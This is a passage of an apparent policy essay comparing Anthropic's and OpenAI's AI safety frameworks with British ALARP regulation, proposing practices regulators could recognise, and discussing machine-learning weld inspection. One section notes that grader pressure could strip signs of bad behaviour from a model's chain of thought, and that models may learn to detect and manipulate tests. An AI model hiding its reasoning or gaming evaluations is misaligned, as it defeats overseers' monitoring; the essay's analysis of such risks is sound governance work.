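Developers' own frameworks are easier to change than a code or a law. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy, version 3.0, in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, which could have meant pausing until the necessary safeguards were ready. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that "we cannot commit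 to following them unilaterally".

The two lists can differ greatly. For AI that could automate most research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, published reports and close monitoring of its internal development work, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level of security first.

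Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

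The first argument is that pausing could make the world less safe, not that safety costs too much money. If true, this would be a good reason not to pause, but Anthropic's claim relies on predictions about how rivals would behave, how much worse their safeguards would be and how much good Anthropic's research would do. A company also benefits commercially from reaching this conclusion. HSE would not accept a relaxation based on such a forecast, since it expects circumstances to have changed first. Anthropic says that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

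The problem in the second argument is real, but a company could address it without removing the commitment, by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research had become difficult and more subjective than it would like, which seems a good reason to make the decision independent.

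In an online discussion of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional. Anthropic replies in general terms that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it had that freedom before it wrote any policy. The old commitment was valuable because it applied even when pausing would be expensive, which is when a company most needs such a commitment.

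Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include programs that block dangerous requests. This works much like a rule against reverse ALARP, because the company can argue about further measures but has promised not to weaken the ones it has. It did give up a promise about future safeguards. Even British rules might have allowed that, since HSE lets a company that has gone beyond good practice return to it, and no regulator had recognised the old policy as good practice.

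Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This test is weaker than ALARP because it considers the whole model rather than each safeguard. Suppose a model brings £10 billion of benefits and causes £1 billion of expected harm, and a £50 million safeguard would prevent £400 million of that harm. The model passes Anthropic's test without the safeguard, but ALARP would require the company to add it.

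The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt with competition more narrowly. It allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

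This is a cost-benefit argument in which the benefit of safeguards depends on what competitors do. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But its competitors can make the same argument. Suppose two developers have similar models, and criminals will use whichever one has no filter.

| Filters in place | Yearly cost | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £100 million |
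| Developer A's only | £20 million | £100 million |
| Developer B's only | £20 million | £100 million |
| Both | £40 million | £0 |

If B has no filter, A's filter prevents no harm, and A can justify removing it. B can then use the same argument against installing one. Yet the two filters together cost £40 million and prevent £100 million of harm, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports having both. Real criminals do not switch so easily, so each filter would prevent some harm by itself. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the other developer also slows the decline in safeguards, but OpenAI's safeguards still depend on those of the least careful company with a comparable system.

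Neither company can solve this problem alone, which is a strong argument for a shared standard. If a regulator required both filters, neither developer could use the other's omission as an excuse. Anthropic similarly thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate.

### Which practices could a regulator recognise now?

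Even before the whole field has settled, regulators could recognise a few practices that are already feasible and clear enough to check, and leave developers free to argue about the rest.

One candidate is evaluation by outsiders before release. Companies that sign the European code must tell the AI Office whether and how independent evaluators influenced their decision to release a model. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

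A rule that only required an "outside evaluation" would be too easy to satisfy, because a company could give a friendly consultant two days with the finished product. The code sets more detailed conditions for evaluators who study a model after its release. A company must give them free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer). The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A regulator could require similar conditions before release, but would have to set a shorter timetable for urgent findings.

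Published safety reports are another candidate. They cost little compared with developing a model, and a regulator can easily see whether a company has produced one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law does not require an independent audit or stop a company from weakening its framework, but it does make it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

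The third candidate concerns training models that write out a chain of thought. During training, a grader, often another program, scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. If the grader also penalises suspicious reasoning, training may remove the signs of bad behaviour from the chain of thought without removing the behaviour. People who monitor the reasoning would lose a useful warning. Developers could avoid this by hiding the chain of thought from the grader.

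An inspector could easily check compliance with this rule by looking at what the grader received. The rule would also make cost arguments easier to handle. Suppose a developer found that letting the grader see the reasoning made its models cheaper to train. Under HSE's approach, the saving would be irrelevant. The developer would have to show that some other method could detect bad behaviour at least as well, which it could do without knowing how often bad behaviour leads to a catastrophe.

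The comparison would still be difficult. Anthropic warns that AI models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests, so two monitoring methods could look equally good in a test but differ in real use. The case for protecting the chain of thought is also newer than the case for outside evaluation. Feakins and colleagues mention that developers might adopt models that perform better but whose reasoning is obscure, which would make protecting the chain of thought less useful.

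All three practices help people discover a danger rather than control it. HSE prefers good practice that removes a hazard or controls it with engineering, so a regulator should also look for such safeguards. Filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons are a plausible start, because a regulator could require any replacement to stop at least as many attempts in the same tests.

The AI Office seems the best placed to recognise such practices in Europe, because it can compare the unredacted frameworks of the companies that sign the code. Standards bodies have more experience of writing technical rules, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept. Courts could also find, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry had been too slow to adopt a precaution, but normally only after somebody had suffered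 harm.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the European code could influence what the rest of the world expects of developers. That would give regulators elsewhere a starting point, but they should not treat every practice that developers share as good practice. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines material from the code, developers' existing policies and SB 53, but METR says it does not believe the result is state of the art.

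Recognising a practice early could also entrench the wrong one. The code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and a regulator could review its list of recognised practices just as often. A practice should stay on the list until the regulator replaces it or has evidence that it does not work. If recognition expired automatically after a year, a protection could be lost because the regulator had not had time to renew it.

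### Replacing an established method with a machine-learning model

Missing standards are mostly not a problem when a company uses AI to do a job that people already do by an established method. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, an engineering paper, gives the example of using machine learning to examine X-ray images of welds. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or unhelpful outputs, and compares that risk with the model's benefits and with the risk of the existing method, which also makes mistakes.

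Such a comparison can use real data. Suppose trained inspectors miss 10% of defective welds, and a model misses 5 of 100 defective welds in a test. The model looks twice as good, but a model no better than the inspectors would do this well by luck about 6% of the time. If it missed 10 of 200, that chance would fall to about 1%. The company can therefore decide whether more testing is worth the cost, a question the paper also considers. A frontier developer cannot collect such data on catastrophes, because it cannot run repeated trials of them.

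The test images must resemble the images the model will check in use. A model that does well on straight pipes may do badly on bends, or on images from a new camera. It may also make the same mistake on every weld of a certain type, whereas several inspectors might make different mistakes and catch one another's. The company could manage this risk by running the model alongside the inspectors for a while before relying on it.

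Suppose the model misses 12% of defects but saves £1 million a year in inspectors' wages. If the extra missed defects cause £50,000 of harm a year, the company would save £20 for every £1 of harm. It could then argue that the cost of keeping the inspectors is grossly disproportionate, even if the threshold is a factor of 10. This argument is reverse ALARP, and a method that weighs all the model's benefits against its risks could allow it. HSE's rule would not allow it, because the model protects people less well than the established practice. The company could still use the model to check the inspectors' work, or to choose which welds they should examine twice.
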